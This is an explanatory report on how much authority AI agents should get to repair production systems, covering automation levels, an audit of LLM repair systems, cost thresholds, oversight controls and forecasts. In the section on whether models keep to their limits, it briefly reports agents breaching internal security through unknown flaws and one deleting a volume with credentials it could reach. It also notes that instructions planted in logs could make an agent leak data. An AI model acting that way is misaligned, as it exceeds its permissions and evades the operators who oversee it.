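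Drills also cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Reed recommends practising ways to buy time, so that engineers can keep a service stable while they work out what is wrong. In the payment incident, they might limit retries from checkout, which would help whether the cause was a leaking cache or a surge of shoppers. All this practice takes working hours. Bainbridge saw that the most successful automated systems may require the most spending on training standby staff, even though it is hardest to justify there because those systems hardly ever need a person.

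## How much authority should a machine have to repair itself?

A machine should be free to make repairs whose mistakes are easy to reverse, but it should ask a person before making one that could do more damage than the outage. Which repairs need approval depends on how often the machine is right, how much damage a wrong repair would do, and how long a person would take to respond. Researchers have tested very few AI systems that repair anything on their own, so a company that wants one will have to collect much of the evidence itself.

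### Automating each function separately

A company can automate some parts of a job more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each one anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic. In the payment incident, a system might collect the memory graphs and trace the fault to the cache by itself. It would then offer the engineer a choice between a rollback and a restart, and carry out the one the engineer picks. That is an L3 system, with three functions automated and the choice of action left to a person.

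Parasuraman and his co-authors decide how far to automate a function by looking first at the effect on the people involved, including their workload, their awareness of what the system is doing and their skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. A company might therefore leave a decision to its engineers even if a machine makes it well, because the engineers will need the practice when the machine fails.

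The framework describes designs better than it predicts how well people will work with them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulations of industrial plants, agree with the researcher Kaber that people's performance probably depends on more than how they process information. So the four functions are a useful checklist, but a company still has to test its design with its own engineers.

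### What 22 systems did in their tests

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and rated each by the highest level of authority it exercised in its evaluation, regardless of what its developers intended. Fourteen only gave advice (L1). Six chose their own queries but changed nothing (L2). None was tested at L3, where a person approves each repair. Two acted alone within fixed limits (L4).

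Some systems rate lower or higher than their descriptions suggest when they are rated by what they did. One system writes repair scripts that are meant to run under supervision, but its developers tested only the scripts, so it counts as L1. In mABC, several agents vote on the cause of a failure, but they only discuss evidence somebody else selected, so it is also L1. Nissist's developers call it a copilot, but it carries out any action its software supports and passes the rest to an engineer, which makes it one of the two L4 systems. The other is Stratus, the agent that undoes its own failed repairs.

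The audit also grades the evidence for each system, from E0 for an untested design to E4 for a controlled comparison on a live service that measures both recovery and harm. Stratus has only benchmark results (E1). Nissist has a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents (E3), but the study did not examine what happens when a repair has to be undone. Twelve of the 22 systems reached E3, but mostly for advice or investigation, and a deployment shows that people use a system, not that outages got shorter. Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result anywhere, for Narya, Microsoft's controller for failing cloud servers. Narya chooses from a short list of actions and does not use a language model.

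This lack of evidence doesn't show that autonomous repair fails. To measure how often a repair system makes mistakes on a live service, a company has to let it make some, and customers suffer the consequences. The audit also covers only published systems that their developers described and tested in enough detail. It leaves out Google's AI Operator, which already repairs minor incidents on its own.

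The empty L3 category probably reflects what researchers choose to publish, since companies do use supervised repair. At LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, an agent can propose a change to production data and a person approves it. In the stricter version, nobody can approve a change they proposed themselves. The software then rereads the record just before writing and rejects the change if the record no longer matches its expected state. LegalZoom accepts the delay for production data but calls it overhead for frequent, low-risk changes. It also found the two-person rule hard on a small on-call team, so it treats the rule as adjustable.

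### When acting beats waiting

A simple calculation helps to decide which repairs need a person. Suppose the payment outage costs the shop $10,000 a minute and the on-call engineer needs 15 minutes to respond. A correct repair made now saves $G$ = $150,000 compared with waiting. A wrong one costs $H$. If the repair has a chance $p$ of being right, acting beats waiting on average when

$$pG - (1-p)H > 0$$

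which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

The threshold depends heavily on the repair. It also rises when an engineer at a desk can respond in two minutes, because letting the machine act alone then saves only $20,000.

| Repair | Cost if wrong ($H$) | Threshold at night ($G$ = $150,000) | Threshold by day ($G$ = $20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback that the system can reverse in two minutes | $20,000 | 12% | 50% |
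| Change that could destroy the customer database | $5 million | 97% | 99.6% |

A threshold of 12% lets the system act when it is probably wrong, but the shop still ends up slightly better off if one rollback in eight succeeds, because seven failures cost $140,000 and one success saves $150,000. The best model in R2Act proposed a valid repair for 60% of incidents, which is well above this threshold but far below the one for the database.

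Instead of acting now or waiting for a person, an agent can gather more evidence. If it is 50% sure that a rollback is the right repair, it could spend another minute on queries. That minute costs $10,000, but if it raises the chance of being right to 90%, the expected saving rises from $65,000 to $124,000. A low threshold therefore justifies acting immediately only when more evidence would be slow to gather or unlikely to help.

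The formula also assumes that the engineer always gets the repair right. If approvers catch only a share $c$ of wrong repairs, waiting prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{cH}{G+cH}$$

The students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues caught 57% of wrong diagnoses. If a human approver catches errors at that rate, the threshold for the database at night falls from 97% to 95%. Even an approver who misses nearly half the errors is worth waiting for when a mistake could cost $5 million.

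### What the calculation leaves out

$H$ is the hardest number to estimate. PocketOS's agent guessed that deleting a volume would affect only the test environment, and a calculation based on that guess would have approved the deletion. A small chance of a large loss can also raise $H$ considerably. If a wrong rollback normally costs $20,000 but has a 1% chance of corrupting the database and costing $5 million, the average cost of a mistake rises to $69,800, and the threshold rises from 12% to 32%. A company may therefore gain more from testing its undo procedure than from improving the diagnosis.

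$H$ also changes over time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means sending no more traffic to one group of Google's machines. This may be safe on a normal day but dangerous at a regional peak, when the other groups have no room for the extra traffic. They also warn that rollbacks are becoming riskier. As AI speeds up programming, dozens of changes may follow the faulty one before anyone notices the fault, and going back to the last good version could remove security patches released in between. A company that approved automatic rollbacks when it released software weekly should reconsider them when it releases 20 times a day.

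The chance that a repair will succeed is no easier to establish. An agent is well calibrated if its repairs succeed 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An agent that reports 98% confidence but is right 85% of the time would clear the 97% threshold for the database, and each such repair would cost the shop an average of $622,500.

To check, the company has to count results, and high thresholds need a lot of them. It would take 99 correct repairs in a row to be 95% confident that an agent is right at least 97% of the time, because

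$$0.97^{99} \approx 0.049$$

A large company will seldom have enough cases of the most dangerous repairs to justify letting the agent make them unsupervised. It may restart 99 programs in a day but take more than a decade to switch over a master database that many times.

Finally, the calculation treats each repair as independent of the others. If one agent looks after 200 services and a monitoring fault makes them all look broken, it may roll back all 200 at once. At $20,000 each, that would cost $4 million, and probably more, since services that could have covered for one another would all be restarting. Requiring several agents to agree helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time will all be wrong together in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but this could rise to as many as one in ten if they share the same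 false assumption.

### Should agents answer the alarm first?

People who want agents to have more authority mostly argue from speed and scale. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) says companies set alarm thresholds high and ignore weak signals to limit how often they wake engineers. An agent could examine thousands of these signals, such as a queue slightly off its weekly pattern, and call an engineer only when it gets stuck. Google's engineers expect AI to produce up to four times as much code, and they doubt people could operate all of it by hand.

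Tane sells software for this purpose, but his proposal is cautious. He wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change, with supporting evidence, that a person accepts or rejects. This puts permanent fixes at L3. He also lets agents make some repairs automatically but doesn't specify which, and the question of authority is hardest for those repairs.

He suggests that companies test the idea by giving an agent read access and having it analyse their noisiest alarm for two weeks. Each time the alarm goes off, the agent posts its conclusion before an engineer looks, and the company counts how often the engineer concludes something the agent didn't. The comparison is fair only if the engineer reaches a conclusion before seeing the agent's. Even then, the test would measure only diagnosis, not repair.

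Others think agents should only investigate. Chawla, who used to lead platform teams at the software company Confluent, says that most of his teams' incidents ended in one of three crude repairs: rolling back a change, restarting a component or adding capacity. The repairs took minutes to apply, and the hard part was finding the cause. He therefore wants the agent to find the cause and a person to decide what to do, and calls automated repair risky and mostly unnecessary. Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, similarly trusts agents to sort alerts and do initial analysis, but not to handle novel incidents or act autonomously.

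Agents that only inform people can shorten outages. In an A/B test at Google, a tool that shows on-call engineers a likely cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google also reports a reduction of about 44% from dashboards that automatically gather the relevant evidence, though only for the incidents they support. AWS says that customers who tried its DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents and writes repair plans, reported recovery times up to 75% shorter, but this is a seller's best-case figure. AWS also points out that somebody still has to write, test and deploy the fix, and proposes automating that part too.

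Chawla's experience also supports Tane's side. If three simple repairs end most incidents, engineers have only three kinds of action to limit and test. As agents find causes faster, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of each outage. Tane has the better argument when it is three in the morning and the system can reverse a rollback in two minutes. Chawla's caution makes more sense for an unfamiliar failure, where nobody can estimate how likely the machine is to be right or how much harm a mistake would do.

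An agent that can't make changes can still do harm. Budichenko warns that a malicious instruction planted in the logs could make an investigating agent leak passwords or customer data.

### Earning and losing authority

Some companies expand an agent's authority one kind of repair at a time. At Google, an agent starts by proposing repairs that a person must approve. It may act alone in a particular situation only after it has built a sustained, statistically significant record of success on real incidents for which an expert has confirmed the right repair.

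Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. An agent that recommends "a rollback" gets no credit unless it names the right program and version. Google collects the confirmed answers during ordinary work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system lists the repairs the engineer probably made, and the engineer accepts or corrects the list. AI Operator currently acts alone on minor incidents and needs approval for critical operations.

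Google can also withdraw authority for a single repair. The agent sends its request to separate control software, which does a dry run and checks whether any other action is in progress. If the risk looks high or the system is in an unusual state, an engineer must approve the repair. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent's actions, block new ones or revoke all agents' permission to act alone. However, a large outage would probably trigger many requests for approval just when engineers are busiest.

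Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but they give no figures for how often the repairs it made without approval worked or did harm. Their A/B test covered only the tool that advises engineers. Google could run the same kind of test on autonomous repair, which would provide better evidence than any benchmark score.

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, does report results for repairs made without approval. Malik works on networking at Microsoft Azure and describes a system that repairs routers, switches and other network equipment at a major cloud provider. Its agents can rise through five levels:

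1. The agent suggests repairs and a person carries them out.
2. The agent carries out repairs that a person has approved.
3. The agent acts alone and a person reviews the repair afterwards.
4. The agent acts without human involvement on approved kinds of incident.
5. The agent also revises its own procedures in the light of results.

To move up a level, an agent must stay within set limits on five measures for a minimum period: how many incidents it resolves correctly, how long it takes, how many of its actions are wrong or unnecessary, how often the system has to undo them, and how often people overrule it. If it fails too often on one kind of incident, it drops to a lower level for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Treating each kind of incident separately is sensible, since an agent that handles failed links well may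 still be poor at correcting bad settings.

Malik reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes by itself, in minutes instead of hours. It takes unneeded action in fewer than 5% of cases, and he says none of these affected customers. These results are impressive for a live network but hard to judge, because Malik does not give the number of incidents, the limits for promotion or the length of the trial period. There could have been 50 unneeded repairs or 50,000. The comparison with people may also make the agents look better than they are, because the incidents they handle alone are the well-understood ones.

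The five measures can mislead too. If engineers stop checking the agent's decisions, they will overrule it less often, and it will look more trustworthy. Malik's system monitors for relapses during a set period after each repair, so it will miss a slow fault, such as a memory leak, if the period is too short. Counting how often the same fault comes back would help reveal repairs that only seemed to work.

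Zhao and colleagues would make an agent pass through more stages before it may act alone. It would first work on past incidents, then investigate live ones without changing anything, then make repairs that a person approves. It could act alone only after repeated success in live investigations and small trials. They recommend starting with a repair that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. They expect wider authority to come from many narrow permissions, each supported by its own evidence, rather than from one agent that may do anything.

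They would withdraw a permission whenever the tools, the telemetry or the limits change significantly, because the evidence then comes from a different system. This is hard to reconcile with Malik's top level, where an agent rewrites its own procedures and so keeps changing what the company tested. Each important revision ought to require another trial.

### Do models keep to their limits?

All these schemes depend on agents staying within their authority, and capable models don't always do so. Hochstein recounts that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. The incident is weak evidence about how often an agent with a narrow repair job would exceed its limits, but it shows that a company can't assume its agents will obey them.

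Hochstein expects the problem to grow. People can usually predict what their colleagues will do, but he thinks models will become harder to predict as they become more capable. He offers no measurements, and a better model may well make fewer ordinary errors. But an agent that rarely fails can still do serious damage if it takes an action nobody thought to block.

The limits therefore have to be in software that the model cannot change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want Google's tools to refuse any request that could take down production, whether from an agent or a person. Their agents also have no standing access to production and must get permissions for each task. But narrow permissions are of little use if an agent can reach other credentials, as one could at PocketOS. Even good barriers can have flaws, as the Hugging Face incident showed. When a company estimates $H$, it should count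 the damage an agent could do with everything within its reach, including things it has no permission to touch.

### Who answers for the harm?

Zhao and colleagues hold that responsibility stays with the organization that runs the system. Responsibility within the organization is harder to assign. At L3, somebody approved the repair, though that person may have had two minutes in the middle of the night to judge it. At L4, the decision belongs to whoever set the limits, perhaps months earlier. Malik calls for clear ownership of agents' decisions and concedes that technical measures alone don't settle the matter.

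Good records at least let investigators find out what happened. Google gives each agent an identity separate from any person's and keeps a permanent record of its actions, so investigators can tell an agent's change from an engineer's. A company could also record who approved each permission and what evidence they relied on.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for some of these systems. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The organization using it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act lets the degree of oversight vary with the risk and the system's autonomy,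 and doesn't require people to approve every action, so an L4 system could comply if its operators could monitor it and intervene.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

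The term "safety component" also excludes a lot of repair software. The Act's introductory text gives fire-alarm controls in cloud data centres as an example, and these do a very different job from a program that rolls back a payment service. An online shop's repair agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. If it made a bad rollback, liability for the damage would depend on the shop's contract with the supplier and ordinary liability law.

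## How far away is full self-healing?

Some companies already let AI systems handle routine incidents without a person, and this could become common within a few years. Unfamiliar incidents and permanent fixes are further off, and no forecaster offers a well-supported date for either. Forecasts are also hard to compare because forecasters define "full" differently, and many of them sell or promote the technology.

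### What forecasters mean by "full"

A forecaster may use "full self-healing" to mean only that the system handles routine incidents, such as a crashed program or a bad release, without human help. A more demanding definition also covers failures that nobody has seen before. The most demanding one adds permanent fixes, so the system would limit the size of the payment service's cache without a developer's help.

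At the start of 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, predicted "full autonomy in detection and remediation" for routine incidents within the year (CNCF, 2026). Agents would find the root cause, match it to a written procedure and carry out the fix. Engineers would still deal with novel failures, and people would still review high-risk changes.

The consultancy Thoughtworks uses an even stronger phrase, "no-human operations", for much the same thing in *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps* (October 2026). The software it describes sorts each request or alert, then either repairs the problem or escalates it to a person, so the phrase means that nobody takes part when things go as expected.

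Palcuie separates responding to incidents from preventing them. He adapts the scale used to rate self-driving cars and puts his own work at level 3, where people and AI respond together. At level 4, AI would respond without people. At level 5, an agent could join any team and learn its systems without help, which he equates with artificial general intelligence.

Telecom companies use a separate scale from their industry association, TM Forum, which runs from 0 to 5 and does not match the authority levels L0 to L4. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), a network at telecom Level 4 detects a problem, works out the cause, chooses a response and carries it out, while people help to set its goals. But an operator earns Level 4 for one job in one part of its network, and only Level 5 covers every situation.

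Australia's NBN Co, for example, earned Level 4 in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and disrupts wireless broadband. Its system, built with Ericsson, predicts the disruption, isolates the cause and applies a fix that it can roll back. No person takes part "in the standard operational flow". The system has real Level 4 authority, but only over a very narrow range of actions.

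### What they predict

Most optimistic claims concern routine incidents. Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of Komodor, which sells an AI agent for running Kubernetes, says the agent solves "something like 30% of the cases" by itself and then informs a person. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* lists rollbacks, restarts and capacity changes among the suitable cases. These three repairs also ended most incidents in Chawla's teams.

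The research firm Gartner (2026) expects 60% of IT operations tools to include AI agents by 2028. The automation vendor Itential quotes a bolder Gartner forecast that the share of IT operations workflows with a human in the loop will fall from 95% in 2025 to 40% by 2028.

The most cautious forecast is for networks that handle every fault without ever needing a person. In *How close are AI-based self-healing networks to a reality?* (RCR Wireless, January 2026), Christian de Looper writes that such networks are "years away". He considers automatic detection mature and automatic repair available in current products, but calls the final stage largely aspirational.

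| Who, and when | Claim | What it covers | Interest | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNCF, early 2026 | Full autonomy during 2026 | Known faults | Promotes cloud software | Talks with large companies, industry trends |
| de Looper, January 2026 | "Years away" | Every network fault | Trade journalist | Comments from network engineers and an analyst |
| Palcuie, March 2026 | Not yet, and no date | All incident response | Employer sells Claude | About a year of real incidents |
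| Gartner, May 2026 | Agents in 60% of tools by 2028 | Presence of agents, not their authority | Sells research and advice | Analysts' judgement |
| Telecom operators, June 2026 | 81% aim for Level 4 or above by 2030 | Selected network jobs | Want lower costs | Their own plans |
| Shwartz of Komodor, 2026 | About 30% of cases now | Mostly simple repairs | Sells the agent | The company's own figure |
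| Thoughtworks, October 2026 | Coming "faster than we expected" | Routine requests and incidents | Sells operations services | Two years of building agents |

These claims are more compatible than they seem. Even if Komodor's agent solves 30% of cases, the other 70% would still need a person, so Palcuie could be right that Claude can't take over his on-call duty. Shwartz's 30% figure also depends on what Komodor counts as a case. If most cases are single crashed programs, the agent may be doing little more than a Kubernetes controller does. The figure also leaves out how often the agent's repairs do harm.

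Palcuie's answer is more credible than most because it goes against his employer's interest. He points out that Anthropic has unlimited use of its own models and researchers close by, yet is still hiring reliability engineers in several countries. Even so, he doubts many people would be surprised if a model could do the job someday.

There is much less evidence about permanent fixes. Thoughtworks says that since early 2026 its more advanced agents have planned solutions, written code changes, tested them in isolation and closed the tickets, with people overseeing the process, but it gives no success rate. A closed ticket is poor evidence of a fix, because a patch can reduce the symptoms without removing the fault, as ORCA's often did.

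### How many companies let AI act alone?

The share of companies that let AI act alone varies widely between surveys. TechTarget reports that 28.5% of respondents to TheCube's May 2026 survey used AI for autonomous actions on networks, while 60% had it recommend repairs that a person then triggered, which is close to L3. Another 10% went no further than recommendations, and 1.2% no further than alerts. When asked for the biggest barrier to autonomous actions, 59.7% chose trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and get comfortable with it.

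Those autonomous actions may be quite simple. DQ Channels' *Why the future of IT operations is autonomous* reports that in an Infosys and HFS Research study of more than 500 large companies, 60% said their most advanced agents still did simple, rules-based tasks. Moving traffic off a failed link would count as autonomous, but networks did that long before language models existed.

Enthusiasm also depends on who is asked. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October 2026 survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. In the survey, 90% of companies wanted autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitated to let AI act without human approval and only 41% felt prepared. Technical staff were more doubtful, with only 17% expecting fully autonomous agents to be a large part of operations in the next few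 years (Kobie, 2026, *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*).

Respondents to a survey by the network-equipment maker Cisco (2026) sounded far more confident. Of the 1,396 respondents, 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight, and 84% expected to work in an "AI-led model" within 12 months. But according to Cisco, all of them also wanted approval gates and a way to override the system. Approval gates are a form of oversight, so some respondents must have understood "full autonomy" loosely.

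People who already run agents report that humans check most of the agents' decisions. The share was 69% in a survey by Dynatrace, another monitoring company. Dynatrace surveyed 919 senior leaders in November and December 2025, all of them responsible for such agents or directly involved with them. The survey covered agents of every kind, so the share for repairs may be higher or lower.

All these surveys measure use or opinion, which is weak evidence of whether the repairs work. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 infrastructure and operations leaders about results at the end of 2025. They reported that 28% of their AI projects fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% failed outright. Leaders most often saw failures in automatic repair, self-healing infrastructure and agents that manage workflows. Many said they had expected too much too soon, and 38% of those who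 had setbacks blamed a lack of skills. The most successful category was software that handles support requests, where a mistake usually does less harm than a bad change to a live system.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Between 2001 and 2003, IBM correctly predicted that systems would provide information and advice before they made decisions, but progress was slow. In August 2026, 25 years after Horn's speech, Ross (2026) wrote in *From infrastructure as code to autonomous infrastructure operations*, on IBM's site, that AI agents were "beginning to participate directly" in operations. He also warned that most companies had not designed their way of working for this.

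IBM's researchers were partly right, because machines did take over restarts, failover and other repairs that engineers could define beforehand. Progress was slower on diagnosing unfamiliar failures and choosing repairs for them, which language models have only recently begun to do.

Telecom operators missed a more definite target. In 2023, 31 large operators and suppliers, including Orange and China Mobile, committed to reaching Level 4 by 2025, according to the research firm Heavy Reading. Some promises were narrower by late 2024, when *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (Serberis, 2024) counted fourteen operators that had announced they would reach Level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. *Rethinking the race to Level 4* (RCR Wireless, 2025) reported that when the deadline came, only 4% of operators said they had reached Level 4, and 23% expected to by 2026.

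By June 2026, TM Forum had confirmed 40 cases of Level 4 at 17 operators, so several operators had kept their promise if it covered only selected jobs. If they had promised Level 4 across whole networks, the target was still far off. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. With 125 respondents, a two-point difference could easily be chance.

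The surveys also disagree on the starting point. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, but a study by the consultancy Accenture put 79% of them at Level 0 or 1. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective. Accenture found that 22% of operators expected to reach Level 4 by 2030, and an IBM survey found the same share expecting it within three years, up from 6% at the time. In TM Forum's survey, however, 81% aim for Level 4 by 2030. Operators may aim for more than they expect to achieve, or they may be aiming for Level 4 in only a few jobs.

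Gartner's forecasts for 2026 are harder to check. In September 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that 30% of enterprises would automate more than half of their network activities by 2026, up from under 10% in mid-2023. TheCube's 28.5% isn't directly comparable because it counts people who use AI for some autonomous actions, not companies that have automated more than half of their network activities.

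Riverbed's survey makes the forecast look too high. It found that companies had automated 19% of their IT operations. Suppose that is an average over all companies, and that 30% of them had automated half of their work. Those companies alone would contribute

$$0.30 \times 50\% = 15\%$$

which leaves 4 percentage points for the other 70% of companies, or less than 6% automation each. That is possible but not very likely. Networks may also be more automated than IT operations as a whole, so the figures can't settle the matter.

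IT Brief New Zealand's *The path to network automation is now clearer and more defined* quotes a second Gartner forecast, that 50% of enterprises would use AI functions to automate the running of their networks after installation. The closest figure for comparison comes from a May 2026 survey of 400 IT and security professionals by the research firm Omdia, which found that 81% were using, piloting or planning to use agents in IT operations. Because the 81% includes people who were only piloting or planning to use agents, it doesn't show whether Gartner was right.

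Gartner's less prominent estimate has held up better so far. In its 2024 announcement, Gartner also estimated that intelligent automation would reach mainstream use in five to ten years, between 2029 and 2034. The CNCF's forecast for 2026 has already fallen short across the industry, judging by the Riverbed results from October, though the CNCF qualified much of it with words such as "may" and "could".

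### What the trend in AI ability suggests

The best reason to expect faster progress now is that AI models are improving quickly. Palcuie ended his talk with a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the longest horizon in May 2026 at 16 hours or more at a 50% success rate, but only about three hours at an 80% success rate.

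*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

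A success rate of 50% or even 80% is too low for most automated repair. At 80%, the on-call team whose self-healing system takes on 54 incidents a year would get about 11 wrong repairs annually. At 99%, it would get about one every two years. Small errors also add up over a long task. TechTarget cites a report from Microsoft Research in which agents corrupted documents 25% of the time over 20-step workflows. An error rate of 1.4% per step would produce that result if the errors were independent.

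METR's figures can give a rough idea of how much shorter tasks must be for a model to reach higher success rates. METR assumes that success declines with task length along an S-shaped curve called a logistic. If $h_{50}$ and $h_{80}$ are the horizons at 50% and 80% success, the horizon at success rate $p$ is

$$h_p = h_{50}\left(\frac{h_{80}}{h_{50}}\right)^{k} \quad\text{where}\quad k = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln 4}$$

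With the May 2026 values of 16 and 3 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolated well beyond what METR's tasks can measure, so they show only the rough scale. Still, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two days may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. A restart or a simple rollback might take that long, but tracing the payment incident from the first alert to the cache would take longer.

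By the same calculation, this could change quickly. Suppose a typical incident takes an engineer an hour. The 99% horizon would have to double four times to cover it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 14 months from May 2026, or until summer 2027. Reaching 99.9% would take eight doublings, or until autumn 2028. These dates make "years away" sound too cautious, but they depend on progress in METR's tasks carrying over to live services.

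### Will that progress carry over to operations?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that METR's trend describes real work. Naam compares it with OpenAI's published data on how its own staff use AI for research. In that data, the length of task that the models could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones because a program has to be able to mark them right or wrong. If the horizon for incidents grew at a third of METR's rate, the 99% mark in the example would move from summer 2027 to the end of 2029.

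In METR's November tests, models also did worse on work that needs judgement than on work that can be checked. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm.

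Operations lie somewhere between the two. A program can measure within minutes whether payments are going through again, which is much easier than judging a philosophical argument. It takes longer to find out whether a patch has stopped a memory leak that builds up over weeks, or whether a risky repair was worth making. So the current trend should help routine mitigation most, and permanent fixes more slowly.

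Real incidents also differ from test problems in the information the model has at the start. Palcuie complains that some benchmarks give the model a neatly packaged problem, unlike an alarm at three in the morning. He says Claude lacks the history of a system, such as why a team never tested the switch to its backup database. A company could record this history, but only if someone remembers that it matters.

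Better models won't solve every equipment problem. David Idle of the networking company Bigleaf told de Looper that many older networks can't supply the data or the control that automation needs. Their owners may have to replace hardware first, and several generations of AI models could come out before they finish. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, thinks the main obstacles are working out what caused an anomaly, undoing repairs safely and deciding who is accountable for them.

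Even if models keep improving, the systems they maintain may become harder to repair. Palcuie worries that cheaper programming will lead companies to write much more software, until the extra complexity cancels the gains from better tools. He says companies could instead use agents to simplify their systems, but calls this "a big if".

Ben Congdon, who works on monitoring software changes, sees the growing volume of new code as a reason to rely on agents sooner. He argues in *Agentic Monitoring* (2026) that engineers already know less of the code they run, whereas an agent can read all of it and watch every metric day and night. In his prototype, one agent reads a service's code and writes a plan for monitoring each change, ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates anything suspicious. Congdon says the prototype has caught problems in systems he knows nothing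 about, with a speed and precision that would have been impossible a year earlier.

Congdon reports no error rates, and a prototype run by its author is weak evidence about other companies. Still, it suggests that the newest models have made detection and investigation much easier to automate. Congdon still launches the investigating agents himself during incidents, though he sees no reason why another agent couldn't. His prototype calls a person when it finds a problem, so it remains at L2.
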